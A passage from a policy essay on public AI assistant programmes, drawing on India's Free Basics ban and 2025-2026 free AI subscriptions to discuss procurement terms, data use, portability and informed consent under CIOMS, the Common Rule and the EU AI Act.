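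The regulator also rejected better disclosure as a solution. It called internet access an "experience good", something people understand properly only after using it. Someone who has never been online can't easily judge what a limited version leaves out. This applies at least as much to AI assistants, because a first-time user has little basis for judging how often the answers are wrong or how much the assistant remembers.

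The regulator also objected that large websites could bargain for a place in a free package more easily than small ones, and that an operator might favour its own services. Operators' licences required them to give subscribers unrestricted access to lawful content, and the regulator considered a price difference an indirect restriction. It argued that the constitutional right to free speech includes the right to receive a range of views.

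The regulator chose a general ban, like those in Chile and the Netherlands, over judging each offer separately, as the United States and the European Union did in different ways. It reasoned that case-by-case decisions would leave companies uncertain, take up a lot of its time and favour whoever could afford the best lawyers. Opponents of zero-rating had also argued that its consequences might be impossible to measure or remedy once it had spread, which is essentially Collingridge's dilemma. Operators replied that nobody had shown any harm. They were largely right about the evidence, since the regulator's case rests on principle and prediction and includes hardly any measurement of how Free Basics had affected its users.

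### Whether some access is better than none

The case for Free Basics was that someone with no money for data could check the weather or read an encyclopedia, and nobody forced her to use it. ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, pointed out that Facebook had opened the platform to any website that met its technical requirements, and that other companies could make similar deals. It conceded that the data collection was a serious worry but thought that every website did the same. In a 2016 post that Sen and colleagues cite, Facebook claimed to have brought online more than 25 million people who would not otherwise have been.

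Critics worried that one company controlled that access. The company decided which sites were free, saw which of them people visited, and put its own product first. If millions of people came to depend on the package, the company would also have great influence over any later attempt to change it.

Much of the dispute is about what the alternative to Free Basics was. The service looks good compared with no internet at all, but much worse compared with a small monthly allowance of free data that works on any site, which the Indian rules permit. Respondents to the consultation proposed several ways to fund such an allowance, including public subsidies and advertising, but most operators said that no other model would work, or at least that none would work better. The ban left poor customers worse off if the operators were right, but if they were wrong, it removed an inferior service that might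 have crowded out a better one.

A supplier offering a government a free AI assistant will make the same argument, comparing it with having no assistant. The ministry should also compare the offer with what it could get from another company for the same effort, or with longer opening hours at the benefits office.

### Evidence from other countries

In spring 2017, researchers for Global Voices tested Free Basics in their home countries of Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines, and rated it on language, content, connection quality, usability and privacy. No version adequately served the languages of the local population, and in Pakistan and the Philippines the app came in only one local language. The researchers found little local content, no email service, and a lack of public service sites and independent news.

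Approval did not give every website equal treatment either. A gatekeeper can accept nearly everyone who applies and still decide what most people see by choosing where to place each service. Each version of Free Basics had about 120 to 150 services outside the main page, most of them in a section behind a drop-down menu that a new user could easily miss. Facebook's own app was at the top of the main page. In Mexico, the only local service on that page was the foundation of Carlos Slim, the billionaire behind Telcel, the operator that offered Free Basics there. Facebook declined to explain the two tiers, according to Global Voices' *Facebook’s Free Basics Doesn't Connect You to the Global Internet* (2017).

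According to the same article, Facebook could record which sites people visited, when, and for how long, even if they never logged in to Facebook, because all traffic went through its proxies. New users had to accept terms of use, a data policy, a cookies policy and a separate privacy policy. All but one were agreements with Facebook that did not mention Free Basics as a party. Facebook also reserved the right to share data with unspecified third parties. In Colombia, a researcher noticed that her Facebook feed changed to reflect what she had read elsewhere in the app. This is one person's observation, but it shows why people should know who can combine their data.

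Users could not always tell what was free, either. Nieman Lab's *What hath Facebook wrought?* (2017) includes a complaint that one service on the main menu showed a warning about data charges as soon as the user tapped it. A warning is better than a surprise bill, but someone with no credit could not have gone any further.

Facebook said the study contained significant inaccuracies, though the statement Nieman Lab printed does not identify any. It also objected that a small group of contributors in a handful of countries could not represent millions of users. This is a fair criticism of any claim about how much people benefited, but one careful tester can establish which languages an app offers or which service appears first.

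Sen and colleagues measured the service from both the website's end and the user's, which the Global Voices testers could not do. They built a news site and an educational site, got both onto Free Basics, and loaded pages on phones in Pakistan and South Africa. In an earlier comparison in Pakistan, pages from the BBC, a cricket site and a job site had loaded at a median of 80 kilobits per second on Free Basics, against 320 for the paid versions. The gap was smaller in South Africa, but the free BBC site never exceeded 600 kilobits per second, while the paid version reached more than twice that.

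To find the cause, the researchers put a 3 MB file on their site and, with each of two Pakistani operators, Telenor and Zong, downloaded it 300 times through Free Basics and 300 times over the paid service. They hosted the file in Germany so that the detour through Facebook's proxies would add little delay. Facebook's proxy seemed to cap speeds at about 150 kilobits per second. The median speed at the phone was 120 on Telenor but only 20 on Zong, though paid traffic was fast on both. The paid service was 4 to 12 times faster. At 20 kilobits per second, the test file would take 20 minutes to load. Free Basics pages were much lighter than that, but a new user could still have concluded that the internet was hardly worth having.

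An operator that earns nothing from free traffic has an obvious reason to slow it down. Facebook did not seem to know what the operators were doing. When the researchers presented their results at its headquarters, the Free Basics team was surprised by how differently the operators limited speeds. A ministry that relies on one company for the model and another for the network could be just as unaware of the service residents receive.

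The researchers also checked whether the service reached poor people by looking at which devices 47,000 visitors to their two sites used. About 28% of all requests came from basic mobile browsers (51% in Pakistan) and about 40% from modern smartphones (31% in Pakistan). So Free Basics reached many people with limited phones, but also many who could probably afford some data. Visitors to two small sites may not be typical, though, and owning a good phone does not prove that someone was already online.

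None of this evidence shows how many people moved on to the full internet, which was the main promise of Free Basics. Neither study followed users over time. Facebook could have found out by launching first in districts chosen by lottery and comparing data purchases there with those elsewhere. The Indian regulator would then have had better evidence than the 1.4 million identical emails it received.

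### India's free AI subscriptions

Nine years after the ban, AI companies began offering Indians free premium subscriptions. These are commercial offers, not national programmes, but they are large enough to show which terms cause problems.

In July 2025, the AI search company Perplexity offered the 360 million customers of the mobile operator Airtel a free year of its Pro subscription, which normally costs about $200 a year (Begeek, *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer*, 2026). The deal gave Perplexity access to a huge market and Airtel a benefit that would help it keep customers (Inc42, *Airtel Rethinks Its Power Play With Perplexity Deal*).

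From 4 November 2025, OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go directly to users. This low-cost tier had launched in India that August at ₹399 a month. Google worked through Jio, whose customers could get 18 months of Google AI Pro, the subscription that includes its Gemini Pro assistant. To qualify in October 2026, a customer had to be over 18 and have an unlimited 5G plan costing at least ₹349, according to Pratahkal (2026), a Hindi-language news site.

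| Offer | Free period | Normal price or stated value | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro through Airtel | 12 months | About $200 a year | The free offer has ended |
| ChatGPT Go from OpenAI | 12 months | ₹399 a month | The first free years have run out, and subscriptions renew at the full price unless users cancel |
| Google AI Pro through Jio | 18 months | ₹35,100 for the whole period | Closed to new customers |

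The deals behind these offers resemble those behind Free Basics. A foreign technology company gets users quickly, a mobile operator gets a reason for customers to stay, and the customer gets a product that the two companies chose for their own purposes. A person's first serious experience of an AI assistant may therefore depend on which mobile operator they use.

The AI offers also differ from Free Basics in important ways. They make a subscription free, but customers still pay for their data at the usual rate. The 2016 regulation concerns the price of data, so it probably doesn't apply to them. It probably would if Jio stopped counting data used on Gemini but kept counting data used on ChatGPT. Customers also have the rest of the internet, so they can check an answer elsewhere or use a rival assistant. Three companies made offers at around the same time, which gave Indians much more choice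 than Free Basics did.

The offers were not mainly for the poor either. Jio's conditions excluded anyone without a 5G plan. That would make it hard to defend the offers as the only access people could get, but it also makes it less alarming if they end.

These offers were worse than Free Basics in one respect, because the free period could turn into a paid subscription. Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) warns that ChatGPT Go renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels. The first subscribers reached their renewal date on 4 November 2026. Users have to look up their own date, which depends on when their free year began. Someone who forgets to cancel would pay ₹4,788 over the following year.

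Some people who tried to cancel reportedly received an offer of ₹99 a month for three months. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes advice to give price as the reason for leaving and name Gemini as the alternative. OpenAI has not said how it decides who qualifies, or whether the discount is a test. Companies often offer such discounts, but a public programme could hardly charge residents based on their answers to a survey about leaving.

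OpenAI also changed the product during the free year. In August 2026 it announced that adverts would appear below ChatGPT's answers for adults on the Free and Go tiers in India, according to Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*. OpenAI says it labels the adverts and keeps them visually separate from the answers. But the adverts changed the terms that people had accepted when they signed up the previous November, and only users on more expensive tiers avoided them.

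Jio ended its offer for new users, according to Chouhan (2026) in *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users*. Pratahkal was still explaining how to claim it on 29 October 2026, but by 15 November Jio had replaced it with a subscription to the design tool Canva, as Mathrubhumi's *ജിയോ റീചാർജിൽ വൻ മാറ്റം* (2026) reports. A customer who claimed the offer in late October should have it until the spring of 2028, but one who waited three weeks could no longer get it. The stated value of the Google subscription works out at ₹1,950 a month, nearly five times the price of ChatGPT Go, so a user who relies on it could face a steep bill when the free period ends.

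Perplexity's case provides the best evidence so far of what happens after the giveaway. By August 2026 its downloads in India had fallen sharply, but use was holding up and revenue was growing, Begeek reports. This suggests that some people found the product worth paying for. It could also mean that some had become dependent on it, and revenue figures alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

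### Terms to settle before launch

#### Choice of provider

The Indian regulator preferred free data that customers could use on any website. A government could take a similar approach to AI by giving each resident a voucher for any assistant that passes its tests. Residents could then leave a bad supplier without losing the benefit, and no single company would control what a whole country sees.

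This adds work, because someone must test every new version of every approved assistant in every national language. A small country may have the staff to test only one, and may get a better price by promising one company all its residents. In that case, the contract should be short-term and let the government add a second supplier. The public systems that the assistant connects to, such as the booking service for clinics, should also accept rivals. Where there are several suppliers, the ministry should also control the sign-up screen and list the assistants in random order, because the two tiers of Free Basics show how much a company can gain from being first on the page.

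#### Data use

Conversations with an assistant can reveal much more about a person than a list of visited websites, so the contract should state who may read or store them, for what purposes and for how long. A reasonable starting point is to let the supplier use conversations only to answer the user and keep the service safe. Advertising, training new models and combining the data with the company's other products would each need the user's separate agreement.

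The strictest rule would be to delete every conversation immediately, but that would also prevent anyone from finding out whether the assistant was giving dangerous advice. It makes more sense to let an independent monitor see a protected sample of conversations and to bar the ministry from looking up what a particular resident asked. The contract also has to bind every company involved in providing the assistant. A mobile operator that distributes it already has its customers' names and often their identity numbers, so it should not learn what they ask.

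#### Price after the free period

A public offer should never become a paid subscription unless the resident actively agrees to pay. When the free period ends, the account should switch to a free version or close after several warnings. The original offer should state the price for at least the following year. New adverts would also change what residents agreed to, so the contract should rule them out for the whole period or say from the start that they are coming.

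The ministry faces the same risk on a much larger scale. Suppose a company supplies an AI assistant to five million residents free for a year, then asks for $5 per person per month. The bill would be $300 million a year, and the ministry would have very little bargaining power, since by then it may have cut staff at its benefit counters. The government should agree a maximum renewal price before launch and keep enough of the old service running to be able to refuse.

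A supplier may say it cannot predict its costs a year ahead, which is plausible when models change every few weeks. The ministry has less information, so it can't predict them either. The parties could agree on a pricing formula, or on a right for the ministry to leave without penalty if the price rises by more than a set amount.

#### Portability

People who lost Free Basics could in principle still reach the same websites on the ordinary internet if they could pay for the data. But someone who loses an assistant may also lose a year of conversations, the facts it stored about her, and a half-finished application for housing support. This is lock-in, where people would lose so much by leaving a service that they stay when they otherwise wouldn't.

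The contract should let users download their conversations, stored facts and documents in a format that another assistant can read. The government should keep any application to a public service in its own system, so that it survives a change of supplier. The ministry should test this before launch by moving a few hundred volunteers to a second assistant and counting what goes missing. Users can't export their habits, and another model may use the same stored facts differently. But portability makes leaving easier, which gives a supplier that knows this more reason to treat users well.

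#### Published contracts

The public can check these promises only if it can read them. The ministry should publish the contract before residents sign up, including the price, the uses of data, the conditions for renewal, and any payment or favour between the supplier and a mobile operator. Malta has not published the contract for its programme. Lock-in is hard to notice when nobody outside the ministry can see the renewal price, so the price should be public even though, as companies often argue, disclosure would reveal discounts to their other customers. The ministry can still withhold details that would help an attacker.

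The contract should also set a minimum standard for the service and name somebody independent to measure it, as researchers measured Free Basics in Pakistan. For an assistant, the standard should cover response times on cheap phones and slow connections, error rates in each language, and notice before the supplier switches to a smaller model to save money. The contract should also forbid the supplier to use the assistant to campaign on decisions about the programme. Users would remain free to write to the regulator, and the supplier could still argue its case in public.

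Finally, the penalties have to be large enough to matter. India's regulation set a fine of ₹50,000 a day, capped at ₹5 million, which an operator would reach after 100 days. A large operator might simply pay it, so the regulator's power to order the operator to withdraw the offer is the more serious threat. A ministry needs the same power over its supplier. It also needs a second supplier or a working counter that people can use on the day it ends the contract.

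## Getting informed consent from users

Residents can read a published contract to see what the ministry and the supplier have promised each other. Each resident still has to decide whether to use the assistant. Those who accept usually do so by tapping "I agree" under a long document, which may create a contract but is rarely informed consent.

### What valid consent requires

The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), set a widely used standard for informed consent. They require researchers to give people the relevant information, check that they have understood the important facts, let them refuse without pressure, and let them withdraw at any point without retribution. Although the guidelines cover health research, these four requirements are not specific to medicine.

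The Common Rule sets out in more detail what people must be told. Under section 46.116 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*45 CFR Subtitle A*, 2019), consent has to begin with a short account of the information most likely to help someone decide. Organisers must also tell people the trial's purpose, its foreseeable risks, the alternatives and whom to contact. The text must not appear to release the organisers from liability for negligence. Companies often limit their liability in their terms of service, so a ministry can't simply paste the supplier's terms into a consent form.

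Clicking to accept terms of service meets all four requirements poorly. The terms describe what a company might do over many years and include little about any particular trial, even when they contain plenty of information. For example, nobody could have learned about the emotional contagion study from Facebook's general data use policy.

Understanding is the biggest problem, because hardly anyone reads the terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked shoppers on software sellers' websites and found that almost none opened the licence agreement. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked university students to join a fictitious social network. Most skipped the privacy policy, and nearly all missed a clause that demanded their first-born child as payment. Students joining a website have little at stake, so someone applying for a disability benefit might read more carefully. But a ministry would need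 evidence of that before treating a click as proof of understanding.

Users also have to consent to every use of their data or none. Someone who objects to one use has to give up the assistant, which may leave her with only slow service at a counter. To withdraw later, she usually has to close her account, and she may never find out what happens to the conversations the company has already used.

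Writing longer terms would probably make things worse. An advisory committee told HHS in 2013 that ethics boards often made researchers add statements of little or no value, and that the extra length arguably made consent less effective. No experiment backed the committee's opinion, but it fits with what happens when people are shown long terms online.

### Five separate decisions

The terms of a national programme could ask a resident to accept five quite different things.

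Users of the assistant risk getting wrong answers. If they also join a comparison of two versions, they are assigned one at random, regardless of which would suit them better. Letting researchers study their conversations means strangers may read about their health or marriage. If the company trains a model on those conversations, the conversations help shape a product that may be used after the trial ends and in other countries. And if the assistant acts for users, it can make a mistaken booking or benefit claim in their name.

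A person can sensibly accept one of these and refuse the others. Someone asking how to leave a violent husband may badly want an answer but not want any researcher to read the question. Bundling the decisions would force her to choose between privacy and help. The ministry would also learn very little from the acceptances, since even a million could come from people who wanted only the chatbot.

Safety monitoring doesn't fit this scheme easily, because if users could opt out, the independent monitor might never see the conversations in which the assistant gives the most dangerous advice. It seems better to make limited monitoring a condition of use and say so on the first screen. The ministry should not pretend that users have freely chosen it. Research on the same conversations for other purposes would still need separate consent.

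### A consent screen for one user

Suppose Marek, who is 67, opens the assistant on his phone to renew his heating allowance. A layered consent screen gives him the essential facts first, puts the details behind a link, and leaves the other questions until they are relevant. His first screen might read:

> This is an AI assistant from the Ministry of Social Affairs. A private company runs it. It sometimes gives wrong answers, including about deadlines and money. An independent safety team reads a sample of conversations with names removed. You can use the phone line or the counter instead, and we will decide your allowance in the same way.

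Two buttons of equal size appear below this, one for the assistant and one for the phone line and counter. The link leads to a fuller explanation in every national language, with an audio version. The explanation names the company, states how long the company keeps conversations, and describes how to complain. CIOMS prefers leaflets of no more than two or three pages, which is a sensible limit here too.

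The other questions come later, with no boxes ticked in advance.

| Decision | When Marek sees the question | What happens if he refuses or ignores it | When to ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the assistant | Before his first message | He uses the phone line or counter | When the supplier, the data terms or the main risks change, and otherwise once a year |
| Join a comparison of versions | After he has finished renewing his allowance | He keeps the standard version | For each new comparison |
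| Let researchers study his conversations | At the same point, as a separate question | Researchers leave his conversations out | When the research purpose or the research team changes |
| Let the company train on his conversations | In a later session, never during a claim | The company does not train on them | When another company or a new kind of use is involved |
| Let the assistant act for him | When he first asks it to carry out a task | It drafts the form and he submits it himself | Before each important action |

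Marek sees the research questions only after finishing his renewal, so that he doesn't think his allowance depends on his answers. As a result, the comparison will include only people who have already used the standard version at least once. To include first-time users, the researchers could recruit some separately before they start a claim.

The question about the comparison should state in a few sentences that there are two versions, that a lottery will choose which one Marek gets, that both passed the same safety test, and that he can switch back whenever he likes. He then receives a dated copy of his answers and can change any of them on one settings page.

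Permission to act resembles a limited power of attorney more than consent to research. It should specify which tasks the assistant may do and, if money is involved, up to what amount. Marek might let the assistant book and cancel appointments without asking him, but want to check his allowance form before it goes to the ministry. A single permission to "act on my behalf" would cover both tasks, so the assistant could submit the form before he had a chance to catch a wrong income figure.

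The ministry should test this screen before using it. It could show the screen to 300 residents, including older people and speakers of smaller languages, then take it away and ask them whether the assistant can be wrong about a deadline and whether refusing affects their allowance. If 80% answer a question correctly, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. The ministry should set the pass mark beforehand and rewrite the screen if it fails. It should also check each group's result, because the average can be good even if nobody understood one of the translations.

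### When to ask again

Under the CIOMS guidelines, researchers must renew consent after a substantive change in the study, or when new information might affect people's willingness to continue. In long studies they should also check at set intervals that each participant still wants to take part.

Getting consent for AI assistants is difficult because they keep changing. If the supplier replaces the model every four weeks and the ministry repeats all five questions each time, Marek will see 65 questions a year. He'll soon click through them as quickly as he once clicked through the terms. But if the ministry never asks again, he may be using a system that differs greatly from the one he accepted.

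The ministry should therefore write down before launch which changes require asking users for consent again. A new model that passes the same gate, does the same tasks and handles data in the same way probably requires only a brief notice to users. The ministry needs new consent if an assistant that could only explain the allowance form in March can submit it in June. It also needs new consent if the assistant starts remembering earlier conversations or sending data to another company.

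A change in risk is harder to judge. Suppose tests show that the new model gets 3% of benefit deadlines wrong, when the old one got 1% wrong. A reasonable user would want to know this, even if the supplier calls the update routine. But it is usually better to hold the update back than to ask Marek to accept a worse assistant, which would make him responsible for a problem that the ministry can fix and he can't.

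A user's old settings should stay in place until he answers a new consent question. If the supplier can no longer run the old version, it should turn off the new powers for him and keep the assistant working as a plain chatbot where possible. Silence after a notice should never turn on training or allow the assistant to submit forms.

### Withdrawal after training

Marek can stop using the assistant immediately, and the ministry can delete his stored conversations. Researchers can leave them out of future analyses but cannot recall an average they have already published.

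Training is harder to undo. It changes a model's internal numbers slightly in response to each text, so the finished model has no separate entry for Marek that an engineer could remove. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without his conversations, which a company is unlikely to do for one person. There are quicker methods of making a model "unlearn" something, but it's hard to verify that they have removed everything. The next model may also carry some of his influence if the company builds it from the old one or trains it on the old one's answers.

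The company should admit this on the screen. It could say that it will delete his conversations if he changes his mind, but will keep using models already trained on them. It should also wait after he agrees, perhaps for 60 days, before training on anything he wrote, so that he can withdraw completely during that time. It could not keep even this promise without a record of which conversations went into which model.

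This limit is a strong reason to leave training off unless the user turns it on. Marek can undo a bad choice about the comparison by switching back, but a bad choice about training may be permanent.

### Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act

European law contains many of these safeguards, but only for a narrow set of cases. Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets companies test high-risk AI systems on the public before releasing them. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The Act generally excludes research and testing before release, but this exclusion does not apply to tests in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

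The company must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether products comply with the law. The plan covers the aims and methods of the test, where it will take place, who will take part, how long it will last, and how the company will monitor it. The authority has to approve both the plan and the test, but if it doesn't answer within 30 days, the company can treat both as approved unless national law rules that out. This is a poor way to approve a trial on the public, because an overworked office could let one go ahead without anyone having read the plan.

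A test can last six months, and the company can extend it by up to another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability must have appropriate protection. The company must report any serious incident. It must also reduce the danger immediately, or else suspend or end the test. The company is liable under ordinary liability law for damage the test causes.

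Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. For an assistant, this depends on the ministry's rules as much as on the software. Marek can cancel a mistaken appointment, but if the assistant gives him the wrong deadline and he files his claim late as a result, deleting the answer doesn't help him. The ministry could make that mistake reversible by promising to accept the late claim.

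Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can request immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. Withdrawal doesn't affect activities already carried out. A company would probably argue that this rule covers a model it has already trained, although the article doesn't mention training.

*Article 61* of the EU AI Act requires that, before the test, each person receive clear and concise information about its nature, aims and length, their right to refuse or leave, and how to get an output reversed or disregarded. They must also receive contact details and the test's identification number. Their consent must be dated and documented, and they must receive a copy.

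Article 61 of the EU AI Act lists the "possible inconvenience" of taking part but, unlike the Common Rule, does not mention risks. The Act's definition of informed consent still covers serious risks, because it requires that people be told about every aspect relevant to their decision. But a company that copied the list in Article 61 onto a form could easily leave those risks out.

These rules are stricter than the American ones in that Article 60 has no general exception for low-risk tests. The only exception to consent is for law enforcement, when asking for consent would prevent the test. Even then, the test must not harm participants, and the company must delete their personal data afterwards.

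#### Why a general chatbot usually falls outside

The main reason is that Article 60 covers tests before a company puts a system on the market or into service, and most general chatbots are already on the market. Articles 60 and 61 therefore normally won't apply if a supplier randomly gives Marek one of two versions of a launched product, even though a scientist may see the comparison as a trial. Data protection law will still apply, though it doesn't always require consent.

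The other reason is that general chatbots have not usually counted as high-risk, though this may be changing. In May 2026 the European Commission issued its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under the draft, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk if its maker presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and the final version is due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Even if the final text keeps this rule, a chatbot already on the market would remain outside Article 60.

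A ministry could bring itself under these rules if it used a general chatbot to build a system that decides whether claimants qualify for a heating allowance. The European Commission points out that anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the legal duties of its maker. To test the new system on real claimants before putting it into service, the ministry would need an approved plan and the claimants' consent. An assistant that only helps Marek fill in his form would probably not count as high-risk, since an official still decides.

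#### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change Article 61. It widened Article 60, which had covered only tests of AI for the Act's list of sensitive uses, to include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets countries allow similar tests for another group of products, including vehicles. It keeps the consent and withdrawal rules but drops the requirement that people can reverse the system's outputs, which is understandable for cars because a turn can't be undone.

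None of this brings ordinary chatbots into the scheme. The timetable changes probably matter more for a national programme. The testing rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, but the European Union postponed the main duties for the sensitive uses, including benefit decisions, until 2 December 2027. So a company can now launch such a system without meeting those duties, but a formal test before launch requires a plan, approval and consent.

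The gap could last longer than that. Systems launched before December 2027 are exempt from the main duties until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. So for now, the law gives a ministry in a hurry a reason to skip the trial and launch.

Companies can also test under supervision in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where they agree a plan with the authorities. The Commission's detailed rules for sandboxes appeared on 11 November 2026, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian guide to European law. Countries have until August 2027 to get at least one sandbox running.

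A ministry could write the conditions of Articles 60 and 61 into its own contract without waiting for the law to cover its chatbot. It should change only one thing, so that silence from the reviewer counts as a refusal.

### Waiving consent for a comparison of two versions

A waiver of consent is a reviewing body's decision to let a study go ahead without individual consent, on stated conditions. To grant a waiver under 45 CFR 46.116(f), an ethics board must find that all five conditions below hold. "Minimal risk" means roughly the risks of daily life or of a routine examination.

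One trial might compare two versions of an assistant that helps people write letters, where one version writes shorter drafts. Another might compare two versions that advise on disability claims, where one asks fewer questions before it answers.

| Condition for a waiver | Short or long letters | Few or many questions about a disability claim |
|---|---|---|
| The research involves no more than minimal risk | Probably met, since users read the draft before sending it | Probably not met, since bad advice could cost someone months of income |
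| The research is impracticable without the waiver | Doubtful, since the app can simply ask | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Any identifiable data is needed in that form | Met if researchers use only anonymous ratings | Probably met, since researchers must link advice to the result of each claim |
| The waiver does not harm people's rights and welfare | Probably met | Doubtful, since people lose the chance to avoid a risky version |
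| People receive further information afterwards where appropriate | Easy to do in the app | Easy, and important so that people can check their claims |

The disability comparison clearly needs consent. The letter comparison comes close to qualifying for a waiver, but the app could ask users for consent in a few seconds. For a waiver, the researchers would have to show that asking would make the study impracticable, not just that it would be inconvenient.

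CIOMS allows a waiver of consent only if the research would be impracticable without it, has important social value, and poses no more than minimal risk. The social value requirement would exclude some tests that the Common Rule could allow, such as comparing screen layouts to see which makes people spend longer in the app.

CIOMS also expects researchers to consider changing the consent process before waiving it. Researchers might, for example, describe the purpose of a study without explaining exactly how the groups differ. For the letters, users could agree to a comparison of two writing styles and learn at the end that the difference was length. This mostly prevents them from judging the drafts by what they expect to see. Telling users that everyone has the same version would be deception, which CIOMS allows only under strict conditions and never when the risk is more than minimal.

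The Common Rule has a second, looser waiver. Section 46.116(e) covers research on public benefit programmes run by, or needing approval from, state or local officials. The board has to find only that the project fits this description and would be impracticable without the waiver. The provision does not require minimal risk or protection of people's welfare. If the Common Rule applied to a city's trial, the board could in principle use this provision to waive consent for the disability comparison. The people with most to lose from a bad answer would then have weaker protection, although the board would still have general duties to keep risks reasonable.

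Under these rules, if the organisers ask someone for broad consent to store her identifiable information and use it in future research, and she refuses, the board cannot later waive her consent for that. The board could still waive consent if the organisers had never asked, which gives them a reason to avoid the question. A programme's own statute should therefore require them to ask.

### Whether asking would spoil the trial

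Trials of AI assistants can ask for consent on the sign-up screen, which every user passes through anyway. Adding a question there takes very little extra work, even with five million users. The practical argument against consent, that nobody can hold a proper conversation with that many people, applies when staff have to ask each person face to face. The main burden of sign-up questions is on people's attention, so the questions should be few and short.

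A better argument is that asking for consent can bias the results, because people who agree to take part in a trial may be more confident with technology than those who refuse. Suppose 60% agree and the assistant causes a serious mistake for 1% of them, but would do so for 4% of the people who refused. The trial's rate would be 1%, while the rate for the whole population would be $0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 4\% = 2.2\%$. A ministry that moved everyone onto the assistant would have more than twice as many serious mistakes as it expected.

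That is a serious error, but it doesn't justify enrolling the other 40% without asking, because in this example they are the people the assistant would hurt most. The ministry could instead keep the programme optional, and then it would mainly need the results for willing users. It could also have a human adviser help recruit hesitant people, and publish the number of refusals by age group and language.

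Bias also matters less when a trial compares two versions. Everyone in both groups agreed to take part, and the lottery makes the groups similar, so a difference between their results is good evidence of how the versions differ for people who consent. The difference may not hold for people who refuse.

Nor is the number of volunteers likely to be a problem. Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in serious mistakes from 1.0% to 1.2%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding it. Each group needs about

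$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.010(0.990)+0.012(0.988)]}{(0.002)^2} \approx 43{,}000.$$

If only a tenth of five million residents agreed, each of two groups could have 250,000 people. Trials that assign whole towns by lottery need more people, and one resident can't easily refuse something that happens to the whole town.

Medical trials also give some reason to doubt researchers who say that consent is impossible. Some trials that obtained waivers still enrolled more than nine in ten participants with consent, and others asked for consent at only some of their hospitals. If one hospital in a trial was able to ask, the board should ask why the others could not.

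Asking for consent can still defeat the purpose of some trials. A ministry may want to know whether a warning about wrong answers makes people check a deadline, but people who know about the study may check more carefully than usual. If the standard version already has an adequate warning and the new one only changes its wording, it could be reasonable to waive consent and explain the study to users afterwards. Removing the warning altogether would be much harder to justify.

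### Children

A child may be able to use a chatbot long before she can judge what she is agreeing to. A parent or guardian should normally give permission, and a child who is old enough to understand should also agree. In research with children, CIOMS applies the same three conditions for a waiver, so difficulty reaching parents does not justify one by itself.

A parent's permission shouldn't give them access to the child's conversations. A 14-year-old may ask about abuse at home, and sending her father a transcript could put her in danger. The programme needs a separate procedure for emergencies, run by people trained in child protection.

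Children's data should never be used for training. If a parent could consent to it for a nine-year-old, the child's private questions might end up in a model that is still in use when she is an adult. Comparing two versions of the assistant is easier to accept if both are suitable for children and the organisers ask the family first. When the child is old enough to consent for herself, the organisers should ask her directly and offer to delete the data they hold about her.

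Checking ages by asking everyone for an identity document would keep some children out, but it would also link adults' conversations to their legal names. A separate body could instead confirm to the supplier only that a user is over a certain age.

### People who depend on the service

Someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent may agree to anything the benefits office suggests. Similarly, CIOMS notes that patients may fear that refusing to join their doctor's study will affect their care, so a neutral person should in principle ask for consent. CIOMS doesn't treat poverty as making consent impossible. That seems right, because excluding all poor people from a trial of a benefits assistant would exclude the people it is meant to serve.

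In a national programme, the official who decides Marek's allowance should therefore not ask him to join the trial, and shouldn't be able to see his answer. An independent advice centre could explain the choice to people who want to talk to someone. People who cannot read the screen should get help from someone with no sign-up target.

The organisers can also measure whether people are free to refuse. Suppose an allowance took 12 days to renew at the counter before launch, and now takes 8 days through the assistant and 12 at the counter. People who refuse are no worse off than before, and the faster service is a legitimate reason to accept. But if renewal at the counter now takes 30 days because the ministry has moved staff away, people who accepted may have done so only to avoid the wait.

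## Getting permission where people cannot consent one by one

Marek can turn down the assistant and renew his heating allowance at the counter, but most other people in his town use it, and their use can still affect him. Suppose the regional appeals office receives 1,000 cases a month and can decide 1,000. If the assistant makes appealing so easy that 1,500 arrive, the backlog grows by 500 a month. After six months, anyone who appeals waits three months longer than before, even if, like Marek, they refused the assistant.

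A better consent screen would not reach people who never open the app, and giving each of them a veto would face van de Poel's objection to individual consent. Somebody therefore has to decide for the whole town. Public health organisers have faced this problem for decades, and have sometimes skipped individual consent when getting it was inconvenient but possible.

### The malaria vaccine pilot

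RTS,S, also called Mosquirix, was the first licensed malaria vaccine. Between 2009 and 2014, a trial tested it on about 15,000 infants and young children in seven African countries. Among children who got their first dose at 5 to 17 months old, four doses prevented 39% of malaria cases over four years, according to *Malaria* (2020), a set of questions and answers from the World Health Organization.

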